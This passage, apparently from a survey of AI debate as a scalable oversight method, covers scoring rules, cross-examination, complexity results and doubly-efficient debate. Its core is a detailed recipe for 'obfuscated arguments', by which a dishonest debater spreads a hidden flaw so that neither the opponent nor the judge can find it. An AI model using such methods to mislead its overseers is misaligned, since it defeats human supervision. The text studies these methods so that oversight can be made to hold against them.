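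Barnes and Christiano used a proper scoring rule instead, which gives debaters their highest expected score when they state what they really believe. Their rule compares the probabilities the two debaters gave to the actual outcome. If the claim is true, the ratio is 0.9999 to 0.98, or about 1.02 to 1 in Alice's favour. If it is false, the ratio is 200 to 1 in Bob's favour, because he gave that outcome a 2% chance and Alice gave it only 0.01%. The ratios multiply across claims, so over a hundred claims of which two are false, Alice's 98 small gains come to about 7 to 1, while the two false claims give Bob 40,000 to 1. The score is the logarithm of this ratio, and the debaters train to maximise its expected value, so Alice would do better to say 98% as well.

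Probabilities also mislead the judge when claims depend on each other. Suppose Alice's false conclusion follows from A and B together. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so A and B can't both be true, but he doesn't know which one is wrong. If he gives each of them 50%, a judge who treats them as independent will think there is a 25% chance that both are true. Under the revised rules, both debaters answer each of Alice's questions assuming that her answers to her earlier questions are correct. Bob can then give A 50% and B 0%, because B must be false if A is true.

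### Cross-examination

Narrow final rounds make it easier to exploit ambiguous words, because the judge sees little of what came before. In the physics debates, even "the displacement due to the iceberg" had several reasonable meanings. Motte-and-bailey arguments are similar, in that a debater makes a strong claim and, when challenged, pretends to have meant a weaker one.

Suppose an iceberg with an air bubble floats in a tub full to the brim, and Alice argues that water will spill over when the air escapes. She claims that the iceberg then takes up more room under water, and that if it does, the tub overflows. If Bob disputes the first claim, Alice can say she meant only the ice, and the claim is then true because more of the ice is now under water. If he disputes the second, she can say she meant the ice and the air together, and that claim is then true because a full tub has to overflow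 if they take up more room. But no single meaning of "the iceberg" makes both claims true.

Cross-examination lets Bob question a copy of Alice, saved when she finished her opening argument. Before choosing which claim to attack, he asks the copy whether "the iceberg" includes the air, and it answers, "No, just the ice." Bob then attacks the claim about the overflow, arguing that the extra ice under water only replaces air that was already pushing water aside, so nothing needs to spill. Alice objects that she was talking about the whole iceberg. Bob replies that she meant only the ice when she made the claim, and he shows the judge the copy's answer.

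The copy doesn't know which claim Bob will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it had said that the iceberg includes the air, Bob would have disputed that the iceberg takes up more room. Bob may ask about ten times and quote whichever answer he likes, and if the answers conflict, he can show the judge. If the copy refuses to commit to a claim, Bob can quote the refusal when Alice later relies on that claim. The judge reads only the short answers that the debaters quote, so the questioning takes almost none of the judge's time.

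Barnes told Filan that she had first wanted debaters to write down every claim they might need before the debate began. This was impossible, because an opponent can always ask about something that isn't on the list. Chelsea Voss solved this by suggesting that the question be put to a copy of the debater that doesn't know what happened later in the debate. If the copy answers consistently, its answers to all possible questions work like a complete argument written in advance. Bob can look up any line of it by asking the copy, so Alice never has to write it down.

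People can't save copies of themselves, so the researchers needed substitutes. In one version, a debater who gets an unexpected answer can go back to the point where the opponent introduced the disputed term and replay the debate from there. This works only if both sides act in good faith. In another, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the original statement answers the question, which gives debaters a reason to leave clear notes. Barnes and colleagues also proposed that a debater could challenge a suspicious answer and win if their own teammate could tell it apart from the answer of the opponent's teammate. A reader pointed out that, under this rule, a team with less than an even chance of winning should issue a challenge at once, since a blind guess is right half the time.

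*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study of debates between people, dropped the structured format and went back to free text with quoted evidence. It asked judges only for the probability of each answer.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

Cross-examination also extends what debate can decide in theory. Take the NEXP question of whether three colours are enough for a network of 2ⁿ points. For *n* = 100, the proof is a list of about 10³⁰ colours, far too many for Alice to write out. With saved copies, she doesn't need to:

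1. Alice claims that three colours are enough.
2. Bob names two linked points, and the judge runs the short program that defines the network to check the link.
3. One copy of Alice gives the colour of one point, and a separate copy gives the colour of the other.
4. Alice wins if the colours differ, and Bob wins if they are the same.

If Alice answered both questions herself, she could say red and blue for any link Bob named. Each copy sees only one point, so if the copies answer consistently, their answers amount to a fixed list of colours. If three colours aren't enough, every such list gives some pair of linked points the same colour, and a Bob with unlimited computing power can find that pair. If three colours are enough, Alice can choose one valid colouring, such as the first in alphabetical order, and her copies will win whichever link Bob picks. Copies that answer at random will contradict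 each other when Bob asks several of them about the same point.

The same method lets debaters handle long simulations whose states are too large for Alice to write down. She can only describe such a state vaguely, so after a few rounds of splitting the simulation in half, Bob can't tell which half contains the error. Cross-examination lets him ask a copy of Alice from the start of the debate what a particular memory cell contains at a particular step. The copy's answers fix a complete record of the computation, which Bob can follow to a single wrong step that involves only a few cells.

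The extra power comes from the copies knowing less than the debaters. Games where a judge questions two provers privately gain power in the same way. The exhaustive search that keeps open debate within PSPACE fails when a copy can't tell many debates apart and so has to give the same answer in all of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the name "cross-examination" for a simpler method without copies.

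Copying Alice is easy when she is a language model. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* points out that one can ask the same model the question with the earlier messages of the debate removed from its input. Bob must also know how Alice's copies will answer, which is harder to ensure. Barnes and colleagues assume that he does because both debaters are copies of one model, and Barnes told Filan that they would also share internal computations.

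Barnes and colleagues suspected that debate under these rules has no equilibrium, which could make training unstable. A dishonest debater wants to be unpredictable to its opponent, but its own copies have to agree with one another. The researchers compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are copies of each other and teammates lose if they choose differently. A team that always plays the same move is predictable, and a team that plays at random will often disagree.

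The NEXP result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares several training methods by which questions a person could trust an optimal model to answer under each. A commenter objected that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, so safety arguments based on optimal models don't apply to real ones. Another replied that the classes are only an analogy, and that knowing what an optimal model would do is still useful. The objection does rule out a direct guarantee for real systems. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that clever models would find shortcuts through arguments too long for people to follow. They gave up much of that hope when they found that a dishonest debater could make arguments with mistakes that neither side could locate.

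## Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano coined the term "obfuscated argument" for a flawed argument for a false conclusion, where neither debater can find the flaw. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so Bob knows that some step in Alice's argument is wrong. But he can't say which step, and the rules let him win only by pointing to it. Irving and others had already raised the general worry. Barnes and Christiano also observed that in debates between people, dishonest debaters could often build such arguments in ordinary language, and judges had no clear way to tell these arguments from honest ones.

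### The honest argument that looks the same

An obfuscated argument is long, and a few wrong steps make it invalid. Nobody can find those steps simply by reading through it. Because Bob doesn't know where they are, the most he can honestly say about any single step is that it has a small chance of being wrong.

The judge can't learn to reject these arguments by how they look, because a true conclusion may also need a long argument in which every step has to hold. Suppose Alice is now the honest debater and defends a true answer with 1,000 correct steps. Bob, now dishonest, says that there is a flaw somewhere but that he can't find it. The judge sees a complicated argument, one debater who says it is very unlikely to contain an error, and another who says it very likely does. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but a judge who checks ten steps at random in an obfuscated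 argument with one flaw among 1,000 steps also finds no error 99% of the time.

A judge who trusts Alice whenever Bob can't name a flaw will accept obfuscated arguments, which breaks soundness. Siding with Bob instead breaks completeness, because the judge will then reject honest arguments whenever they are long. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscation as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

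Honest Alice can escape this problem only by convincing the judge that Bob would have found any flaw in her argument. If the argument were ten lines of arithmetic, his failure to find a mistake would be strong evidence that it had none. Barnes and Christiano therefore count a case as a problem only if she can't convince the judge of this. Bob might in fact have missed a flaw, or Alice may not know whether he would have. She may also know from long experience with similar questions that he would have found it, but be unable to turn that experience into an argument the judge can follow.

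### The RSA-2048 example

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that a security company published as a factoring challenge. It is the product of two large primes that nobody has published. Barnes and Christiano imagine a debate in which Alice says that the number is prime and Bob says that it has smaller prime factors.

Bob is right and can argue for his answer without knowing the factors. He runs a primality test, which takes a computer less than a second, and proves that any number that fails the test is not prime. One such test uses Fermat's little theorem. If *N* is prime, dividing *a* to the power *N* − 1 by *N* leaves a remainder of 1 for every positive whole number *a* below *N*. A single *a* that leaves a different remainder proves that *N* is not prime, though it doesn't reveal the factors.

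Alice chooses some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

Together these imply her answer, so at least one is false, and Bob has to choose which one to dispute.

The example needs a small correction, because if Alice splits the whole range at X, Bob can always find a false claim without factoring the number. When a number is the product of two different primes, one is below its square root and the other is above it, so Bob can dispute the second claim if X is below the square root and the first if X is above it. Alice can avoid this by covering only the numbers up to the square root, which is enough because every composite number has a prime factor in that range. She then picks X so that the smaller prime seems equally likely to be on either side of it.

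Now exactly one claim is false, and Bob can't tell which. If he could always tell, he could find the factor by halving the range about 1,024 times, so naming the false half every time is as hard as factoring the number. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives another version in which Alice cuts the range into many intervals and claims that none contains a factor. At most two of her claims are false, and Bob would have to check every interval to be sure of finding one.

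Bob can only say that he doesn't know which claim is wrong but that one must be, because his own argument is sound. Alice can say the same about Bob's argument. If the debate follows either argument down to a single small step, one debater will say that the step is correct, and the other will say that it has a small chance of being wrong.

Barnes and Christiano didn't believe that this example would defeat debate in practice, because the two arguments look very different. Bob could probably convince the judge that checking a proof about a primality test is much easier than factoring a 617-digit number. Alice's failure to find a mistake in his proof would then count against her, while his failure to find a factor wouldn't count against him. One reader asked why the judge couldn't check every step of Bob's proof. Here the judge could, because the proof is short, as Barnes also conceded when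 she discussed the example with Filan. The example is better evidence that such arguments exist than that judges will fail to spot them. Barnes and Christiano expected the two kinds of argument to be harder to tell apart in ordinary subjects, and pointed out that even mathematicians have accepted incorrect proofs for years.

### How to build one

Their general recipe doesn't need cryptography. Alice starts with an answer she has to defend, whether or not it is true. She looks for a related subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if her answer is wrong. The subclaim should sound like something an honest debater would say and be strong enough to support her answer if someone accepts it when it is false. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies her answer.

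If the debate turns to the subclaim, there is a 50% chance that she is defending something true. If it turns to the implication, she may assume the subclaim, and there is a 50% chance that the subclaim is false, which makes her false answer easy to defend. Either way, she is left defending something false only half the time, and then she uses the recipe again. After ten rounds, the chance that she is still defending something false is about one in a thousand.

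Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic, where one can check every case. The statement X ⇒ Y ("X implies Y") is false only when X is true and Y is false. Let F be the false claim that Alice must defend, and let A be a statement that neither debater can settle, with a 50% chance of being true. Alice claims both A and A ⇒ F. If both were true, F would be true, so one of them must be false.

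To defend A, she picks another unsettled statement B and claims that B ⇒ A and that (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. To defend A ⇒ F, she picks a third statement C and does the same. Her argument now rests on four claims, which are the leaves of a tree. The table covers all eight combinations of truth values for A, B and C.

| A | B | C | B ⇒ A | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
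| true | either | true | true | true | false | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | false |
| false | true | either | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | false | true | true |

Exactly one of the four leaves is false in every case. Each row covers two of the eight combinations, so each leaf is equally likely to be the false one. Bob knows that F is false and fully understands the logic, but he can't find the false leaf without knowing whether A, B and C are true.

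Alice can repeat the step as often as she likes, each time picking a new unsettled statement Y and replacing a claim Z with Y ⇒ Z and (Y ⇒ Z) ⇒ Z. If Z is true, both new claims are true. If Z is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on Y. Replacing every leaf this way doubles the number of leaves, but if the original claim is false, still only one leaf is false.

The leaves in this version never become easier to check, because each one contains statements that nobody can settle. The example shows how Alice can spread one error over a very large argument, but to fool a real judge, she would also have to end with claims that a person feels able to judge.

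### Why guessing doesn't help

After 20 splits the tree has 1,048,576 leaves, one of which is false. If Bob guesses at each split, he picks the correct side half the time, so he reaches the false leaf about once in a million debates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise says that he can do no better than random guessing.

Over a million debates about the same argument, the chance of finding the flaw at least once would be about 63%. But enough computation for a million debates is also enough to check every leaf. The debate would then add nothing because, as Barnes and Christiano note, the debaters could write out their whole arguments and a model trained to imitate a human judge could go through them step by step.

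Guessing does work when an argument's conclusion holds despite a few errors. Suppose the conclusion is false only if at least 1% of the steps are wrong. If it is false, 300 randomly chosen steps will include a wrong one at least 95% of the time, even if the argument has a billion steps. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can support a conclusion if the argument is small enough to search or fails only when it contains many flaws. They thought many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

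Barnes and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in 2019 in a counting problem much like the one about primes. Their debaters can count small ranges exactly but can only estimate the count for large ones. Both happen to know the exact total for one large range, and Alice claims a total 1,000 too high. She estimates the count for each half and spreads the extra 1,000 evenly, so each half is about 500 too high. Bob has only the same estimates, so he can't tell which half is better to dispute. Each further split halves the error in the disputed range, leaving about one extra item after ten splits. If it takes 20 splits to reach a range the debaters can count, the chance that it still contains an error is only about one in a thousand. This depends on the estimates being accurate, since a bad estimate would add errors for Bob to find.

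### Arguments about physics

A debate in the 2019 work had already shown how this can happen by accident. Barnes argued both sides of a question about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Her honest argument was that, without friction, both must squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. Her dishonest argument was that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster (Bernoulli's principle), so one pipe has higher pressure than the other and its water should travel farther. Barnes was fairly sure that the second argument was wrong, but she couldn't point to the mistake.

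A judge might still have chosen the right answer, because the perpetual motion argument is simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, since weighing two whole arguments would probably stop working in subjects the judge doesn't understand. They wanted judges to settle one small claim instead.

By the end of 2020 the team believed it could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question it had been using. Barnes and Christiano published three of these arguments, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string, as trees. In each tree, the dishonest answers to a set of subquestions must together imply the dishonest answer to the question above them. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the mistake without looking at every claim in the tree, and at the early splits it wasn't clear which half contained it.

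One reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example gave the same probabilities as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false. The debater doubted every part equally, so knowing physics made no visible difference to the answer.

Barnes and Christiano also published two partial trees for honest arguments. These had around 30 claims and were less than half filled in. In the largest disagreement at the leaves, one debater gave a claim a probability of about 100% and the other gave it 96%. A judge who knows little physics would have to decide whether a claim is certain or only very likely, and would often need to be at least 99% sure to rule for the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

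One of these honest trees, about three icebergs, had more than 20 claims, and only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular claim. To avoid this, the debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and buoyancy from both water and air. Honest arguments in this form are therefore long, easy to break and hard to write, so these properties can't be used to identify dishonest ones.

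The evidence for all this is weak. Barnes told Filan that the team had written several such arguments, "eyeballed them" and concluded that a debater could become good at this with practice. She called the result "not very solid" and hoped somebody would test it properly. When a reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws, she said nobody had checked this systematically. Obfuscated arguments were also less clearly useful in free-text debates, where a dishonest debater can already be vague or change the subject.

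*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) draws a stronger conclusion from the same evidence, stating that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the earlier work and is a likely outcome in some settings. A handful of untested examples don't fully support that claim. But if people tried and failed to produce such arguments, that wouldn't be very reassuring either. As Barnes pointed out, people don't usually think this way, while a system trained on debates might become very good at it.

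### From PSPACE to MA

After finding obfuscated arguments, Barnes and Christiano thought that one could trust only conclusions the honest debater could verify with its own computing power. If the debaters run in polynomial time, those conclusions are in the complexity class MA, where Merlin writes a proof and Arthur checks it.

This is easiest to see for an argument that fails if any one of its steps is wrong. If Bob has no idea where the flaw is, his choices are random, and the judge could choose a path by tossing coins instead. The judge is then making a few random checks of Alice's argument, which will miss a single flaw unless the argument is small. If it is small enough to check thoroughly, Alice can write it out in full, as Merlin does.

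Many complexity theorists suspect that MA equals NP. If so, a judge who can already check one system's written proof gains almost nothing from a second debater who can't find the flaws. If the debaters had unlimited computing power, debate could decide any problem in PSPACE, or in NEXP with cross-examination.

Barnes and Christiano never proved the general claim. Some arguments also contain alternatives, where a conclusion holds if either of two reasons does, and it is less clear what simpler protocol would match a debate about these arguments. Barnes told Filan that she had more or less given up on the proof and that the team wasn't sure it had everything right. The drop to MA is therefore a well-motivated conjecture about debates in this format, and a protocol with different rules might do better.

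Barnes and Christiano expected the problem to matter well outside complexity theory. An expert is often right to be 90% confident in an answer, but can much less often write, in a reasonable time, an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A doctor, for example, may recognise a disease at a glance because years of practice have given her concepts that her patient lacks. An argument that avoids those concepts is much longer and may not resemble her own reasoning, so she may be unable to find a flaw in it even though she knows the right diagnosis.

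### Amplification has the same problem

In iterated amplification, a person breaks a question into subquestions for an AI system to answer. There is no opponent who could build a misleading argument, but the person may still split the question badly. Barnes wrote in reply to a reader that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition that includes questions the model can't answer.

Suppose a person wants to know whether RSA-2048 is prime and splits the numbers up to its square root into a million intervals. For each interval, the person asks the model whether it contains a factor. The model doesn't know, and since any particular interval is unlikely to contain a factor, its best yes-or-no answer is always no. That answer is right for every interval but one, yet the person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. Without expanding the whole tree of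 questions, an outside observer couldn't easily tell it from a good decomposition with a correct result.

Barnes and Christiano mostly didn't expect developers to train systems with debate. Barnes told Filan that she expected something closer to amplification, but she studied debate because it is easier to try with people. A debate needs only two debaters and a judge, while a tree of 30 subquestions needs 30 people who don't know what the others are doing. She took a dishonest debater's ability to win or force a draw as a sign that amplification has a corresponding weakness.

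### Knowledge learned from data

Barnes and Christiano assumed there are broadly two ways to know something. One is step-by-step reasoning, as in logic or computation, which debate is meant to check. The other is learning a pattern from many examples. Language models get much of their knowledge this way, and Barnes and Christiano thought debate would handle such knowledge badly.

Suppose two debaters disagree about how to solve a mechanics problem. One says that arguments from the conservation of energy usually give the right answer, and the other prefers to add up the forces. Neither has a proof, but each has seen thousands of problems and found that one approach tends to work better. In principle they could debate this in the usual way. The first debater would say how well the energy approach did on each half of the examples, and the opponent would dispute one of the two figures. They would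 repeat this on the disputed half until they reached a single example, which the judge could check.

In practice, neither debater could play this game. Training leaves a model with a habit that worked, but no record of how well the habit did on each example. To find out which half of the data contains an error, Bob would have to go through the data again for every question that depends on a learned pattern. He may know that Alice's rule is wrong without knowing which of her figures is false. Alice can therefore produce an obfuscated argument without any special skill.

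One reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* was a little more hopeful. They thought it might be hard to build a lie that doesn't soon contradict itself, even about knowledge that comes entirely from examples, such as a language learned from text with no translations.

Christiano proposed a separate method for such knowledge, called imitative generalisation or learning the prior. In Barnes's example, people who know nothing about dog breeds have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky is standing in snow. A model trained on these may learn to call any dog in snow a husky. Imitative generalisation instead searches for a written guide to the breeds. A good guide lets people label the training photographs correctly and seems plausible to them before they look at any labels. A guide that tells them to look for snow would fit the labels but seem implausible, so a guide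 that describes a fluffy, wolf-like dog with pointed ears should score higher. People then use the guide to label new photographs, and a model learns to imitate them.

A guide of this kind would let debaters cite what the data shows without going through it again, but it is hard to write one that covers everything a large model has learned. A guide consisting only of the instruction "do whatever this neural network does" would fit the data perfectly and explain nothing. A complete text version of what AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has learned would be far too long to search for and too obscure to read. In 2021 Barnes said nobody had a version that seemed likely to work.

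### Possible replies

Banning arguments that look like Alice's argument about RSA-2048 may work when the judge already knows that a question is hard, as with factoring. For other subjects, Barnes and Christiano looked for a feature that would identify dishonest arguments and didn't find one. Obfuscated arguments differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its belief, but so do many honest ones, because an honest debater has to replace its own shortcuts with steps the judge can follow.

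Another reader suggested that the honest debater should start a new debate about whether the other side's argument is obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that the honest debater couldn't justify the suspicion. An expert may feel that an approach to a physics problem will get messy, but the only evidence may be the many problems the expert has solved. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might find an argument fishy because using energy usually gives a simpler solution, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. The opposing expert also has to explain to the judge why the argument is suspicious.

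The comments on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* contain a more optimistic idea. Alice has to spread the chance of error thinly over a great many claims, which may be possible only in special cases that people can learn to recognise. Factoring makes it easy because there is a very wide gap between knowing nothing and knowing a factor. Most tasks have smaller gaps. If Alice claims to have found the best hotel in a city, for example, Bob can probably find a better one by searching a little longer. The judge could then give each side extra computing time in turn and see whether the answer changes. Nobody has yet shown which subjects have gaps as wide as factoring does.

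The post proposes a way to test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument depends on. Bob multiplies two primes he chose and asks a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate whether the product has factors in certain intervals. If the copy says there are none, Bob can reveal the primes to prove it wrong. The test works only if Bob can create questions whose answers he secretly knows, and if Alice can't tell them from the real ones.

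This fails for some problems. In a proof-of-work puzzle, which some digital currencies use, the solver looks for an input that makes a scrambling function return a rare kind of output. Whoever sets the puzzle has no quicker way to solve it than anyone else, so Bob can't prepare one with a known answer. If the task is instead to find an input that gives one particular output, Bob can easily prepare a puzzle by choosing the input first and computing the output from it. Another reader objected that the copy could answer "I don't know". This would count against Alice only if Bob's question were about as hard as hers, and the person replying conceded that nobody knew how to state that condition usefully. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later took a different approach, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's claims and doesn't have to name the false one.

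The most practical suggestion is to have both debaters write out their whole arguments in language the judge understands before the debate starts. Each can then quote from the other's text and ask for the sentences that support a claim. If Alice's argument has a gap, Bob can find it by reading. Barnes agreed that this works and said it was close to how she imagined people would run debate in practice. But it only covers arguments that the debaters have time to write, so with polynomial-time debaters it still reaches only MA.

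How serious this limit is depends on the length of the written argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. It would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance, even though the reviewer may question only one line. This documentation could be much longer than the system's own reasoning. If the system needs a million steps to write the code, and documentation that a person can judge grows as the square of that number, the documentation would take a trillion steps.

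## Human judgment as an oracle, and doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. This simplifies the mathematics but hides how often a person has to answer a question, which is the slow and expensive part of supervision. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, ICML 2024) counts those questions separately and also limits the honest debater's computing time. Later theorems, including those by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on prover-estimator debate and by Li and colleagues in October 2026, keep this model of human judgment.

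### Plans that consult a person

In complexity theory, an oracle answers an algorithm's yes-or-no questions in one step each, and the algorithm cannot see where the answers come from. The 2024 model treats human judgment as an oracle. The oracle can also represent other outside sources, such as a web search or a sensor reading.

A task is then a plan, which is a list of instructions, some of which require asking the oracle a question. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, drop any with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and run a statistical analysis on the rest. The analysis is an ordinary computation, but a person has to judge whether a study has a clear flaw. The correct answer is defined as the plan's output when people answer all the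 oracle questions.

When Alice or Bob consults the oracle, this represents a language model predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. The debaters can misreport these predictions. When the judge consults the oracle, a real person answers, so the human effort needed for training is the number of questions the judge asks. After training, the debate can run without people, and the user trusts Alice's answer unless Bob points out a flaw.

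Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras want to use doubly-efficient debate for tasks such as drafting contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Training would cost far too much if a lawyer had to read a whole contract for every training example, so they want the rater to see only a few sentences, however long the contract is.

Under this definition, an answer can also count as correct when it depends on people's mistakes. If most raters misjudge a certain kind of study, the plan's answer is wrong in the ordinary sense, and a perfect debate will reproduce it. The post *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* discusses such errors as a weakness of debate.

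### Proofs that work for any black box

A result relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can consult the same black box, whatever the box contains. Some famous results don't relativise, such as the result that a single prover can convince a judge of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE if the judge asks random questions. The judge first has to turn the problem into arithmetic, with 0 for false and 1 for true. "x and y" becomes *x* × *y*, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*), which give the right results when *x* and *y* are 0 or 1. The judge then replaces *x* with a random number, such as 17, because a false claim that looks correct at 0 and 1 will usually fail there.

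This stops working when the problem includes questions to a person. A computer can store "Does study 6 have a clear flaw?" as a string of zeros and ones, but if the judge replaces a zero with 17, the string is no longer a question and nobody can answer it. The single-prover theorem is false when the problem includes a black box, such as a person's answers. The PCP theorem, which lets a judge check a long proof by reading three bits of a specially encoded version, is also false in that case.

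The PSPACE theorem for debate relativises. In the formula game, the debaters only choose zeros and ones, so a person can answer any question the judge has to ask at the end. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute as claiming that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". A person's judgment may well be a computation, but nobody can write it down as a formula, so a protocol that needs the formula can't use a human judge. The requirement to relativise is a rule of thumb for tasks that depend on human judgment, and it doesn't apply to tasks with an exact definition, such as checking a proof in Lean.

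A second debater helps because he has a reason to look for the first debater's lies. Suppose a plan asks people 1,000 questions and its result depends on every answer. If a single prover misreports one answer, the judge might have to check nearly all of them to find it. In a debate, Bob can point the judge to that answer.

### The same argument in two lengths

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* uses the extended Church-Turing thesis to argue that an AI system's reasoning can be broken into steps that a person can judge. The thesis holds that a standard computer can simulate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. If human judgment and the system's reasoning are both computations, then a version of the reasoning in human-checkable steps exists and is only polynomially longer. But that version can still be far too long to write out, for example if the system needs *n* steps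 and the human-checkable version needs *n*¹⁰⁰.

Suppose an AI system has read so many studies that it can tell in one step whether a trial's control group was suitable. A human rater might need to answer 1,000 small questions to reach the same verdict. If the system's review uses 1,000 of these judgments, its argument has 1,000 steps, which another AI system with the same knowledge could check, but a version that a human could check has a million steps.

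This gap makes recursion attractive. Alice writes out the 1,000-step version and Bob points to one step. Alice expands only that step into 1,000 smaller ones, Bob points to one of those, and the judge checks it. Alice writes 2,000 steps instead of a million. With five levels, she writes 5,000 steps of an argument whose full length is 10¹⁵ steps.

The post represents what the debaters know with a second oracle, which can answer yes, no or "I don't know". It can answer every question that the human-judgment oracle can, and more. The recursion fails when this second oracle answers "I don't know" on the 1,000 top-level steps, because Alice can then offer an obfuscated argument, as she does about the factors of RSA-2048. To be sure of finding her error, Bob has to expand all 1,000, which takes the full million steps.

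### Pointing to one wrong line

Doubly-efficient debate avoids this problem by using only the human-checkable version. It is called doubly efficient because both the honest debater and the judge must run efficiently. The dishonest debater should lose even with unlimited computing power.

For a plan without randomness, the halving method from 2018 already achieves this. Bob reruns the disputed part in each round, and because that part halves each time, he runs at most about 2T steps in total for a plan with T steps. The judge has to read about log T states, which is a lot of reading if the plan keeps hundreds of studies in memory.

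The main protocol needs less reading:

1. Alice runs the plan and writes down the result of every step, including her prediction of each human answer.
2. Bob gives the number of one line that he says is wrong, and the numbers of the earlier lines it depends on.
3. The judge reads only those lines and checks that one step, asking a person at most one question. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

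Suppose the plan covers eight studies. For each one, a person judges whether it is sound and the plan updates a running count. At the end, the plan returns yes if the count is at least five. That makes eight judgments, eight updates and one comparison, or 17 steps. People would accept studies 1, 2, 4 and 7, so the count is four and the correct answer is no.

Alice is defending yes, so the last line of her record must be yes. She wrongly predicts that a person would accept study 5 and does everything else correctly. Bob runs the plan himself, compares the results and points to line 9, her prediction for study 5. The judge asks a person about that study, the person rejects it, and Bob wins. If Bob had pointed to the last line, he would have lost, because "five is at least five, so yes" follows correctly from the count above it. If Alice had got the count wrong, the judge could have checked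 it without asking anyone.

Each debater runs 17 steps, and the judge asks one question instead of eight. With a million studies, each debater would run 2,000,001 steps, and the judge would still ask at most one question. When the correct answer is yes, an honest Alice writes a record with no wrong line, so Bob loses whichever line he picks.

Computer scientists had already developed ways to check computations outsourced to other people's computers. In one version, which Canetti, Riva and Rothblum called refereed delegation in work from 2011 and 2013, a client gives the same computation to two or more servers, at least one of them honest. If the results differ, the client finds the first step where the servers disagree and redoes that step. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes these protocols as simpler and significantly more efficient than those for one untrusted server. But they mainly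 suit fully specified, deterministic computations whose input the client can read in full. The caffeine plan depends on human judgment, so it isn't fully specified, and no rater will read the whole literature.

### When people disagree

Different people often give different answers to the same question. The 2024 model represents this by picking a person at random each time a question is asked, so every question has some probability of getting a yes. The right answer to the whole task is yes if the plan returns yes more than two thirds of the time, and no if it returns yes less than one third of the time.

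The halving method fails here because it relies on one correct middle state. Suppose the eight studies are all borderline, so that half of all people would call each one sound, and the plan returns yes only if at least seven pass. This happens with probability 9/256, or about 3.5%, so the correct answer is no. But Alice can claim that the first four studies all passed, and then that the other four did too. Random raters could have produced these answers, so Bob can't show that any of them is wrong. The pointing protocol fails for the same reason.

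The new protocol has Alice state probabilities and lets chance decide what she writes. Each step of the plan gets one round:

1. Alice states the probability that the result of this step is 1 (for example, that a person says yes), given the earlier lines it depends on.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
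3. Alice writes 1 if this number is no larger than the probability she stated, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks her probability is wrong.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many people that one question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's probability. Alice wins if the two are close enough; otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last line of the record is the answer.

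Neither debater can bias the draw, because the sum is uniformly random as long as one of the two numbers is. If Alice honestly says 50% for each borderline study, she gets seven or more passes in only 3.5% of debates. To get that many in two thirds of debates, she would have to claim about 85% for each. Bob would then stop the debate at the first study, and the judge would find that only about half of the people asked call it sound.

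### How much small errors can add up to

Alice can still get away with very small errors, because no sample of people can measure a probability exactly. Over a long plan, these errors may add up and change the answer. The theorem therefore requires the plan to be K-Lipschitz, meaning that if the probability of a yes changes by at most δ for every question, the probability that the plan returns yes changes by less than K times δ.

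Suppose a plan puts a yes-or-no question to 1,000 people, and each person's probability of answering yes is off by 0.1 percentage points. If the plan estimates the average answer, the estimate is off by at most 0.1 points, so K is about 1. If the plan instead asks whether the number of yes answers is odd, K is in the hundreds. When every answer would otherwise be certain, these errors flip the result about 43% of the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras argue that such a question is close to meaningless, since one mistaken answer reverses the result.

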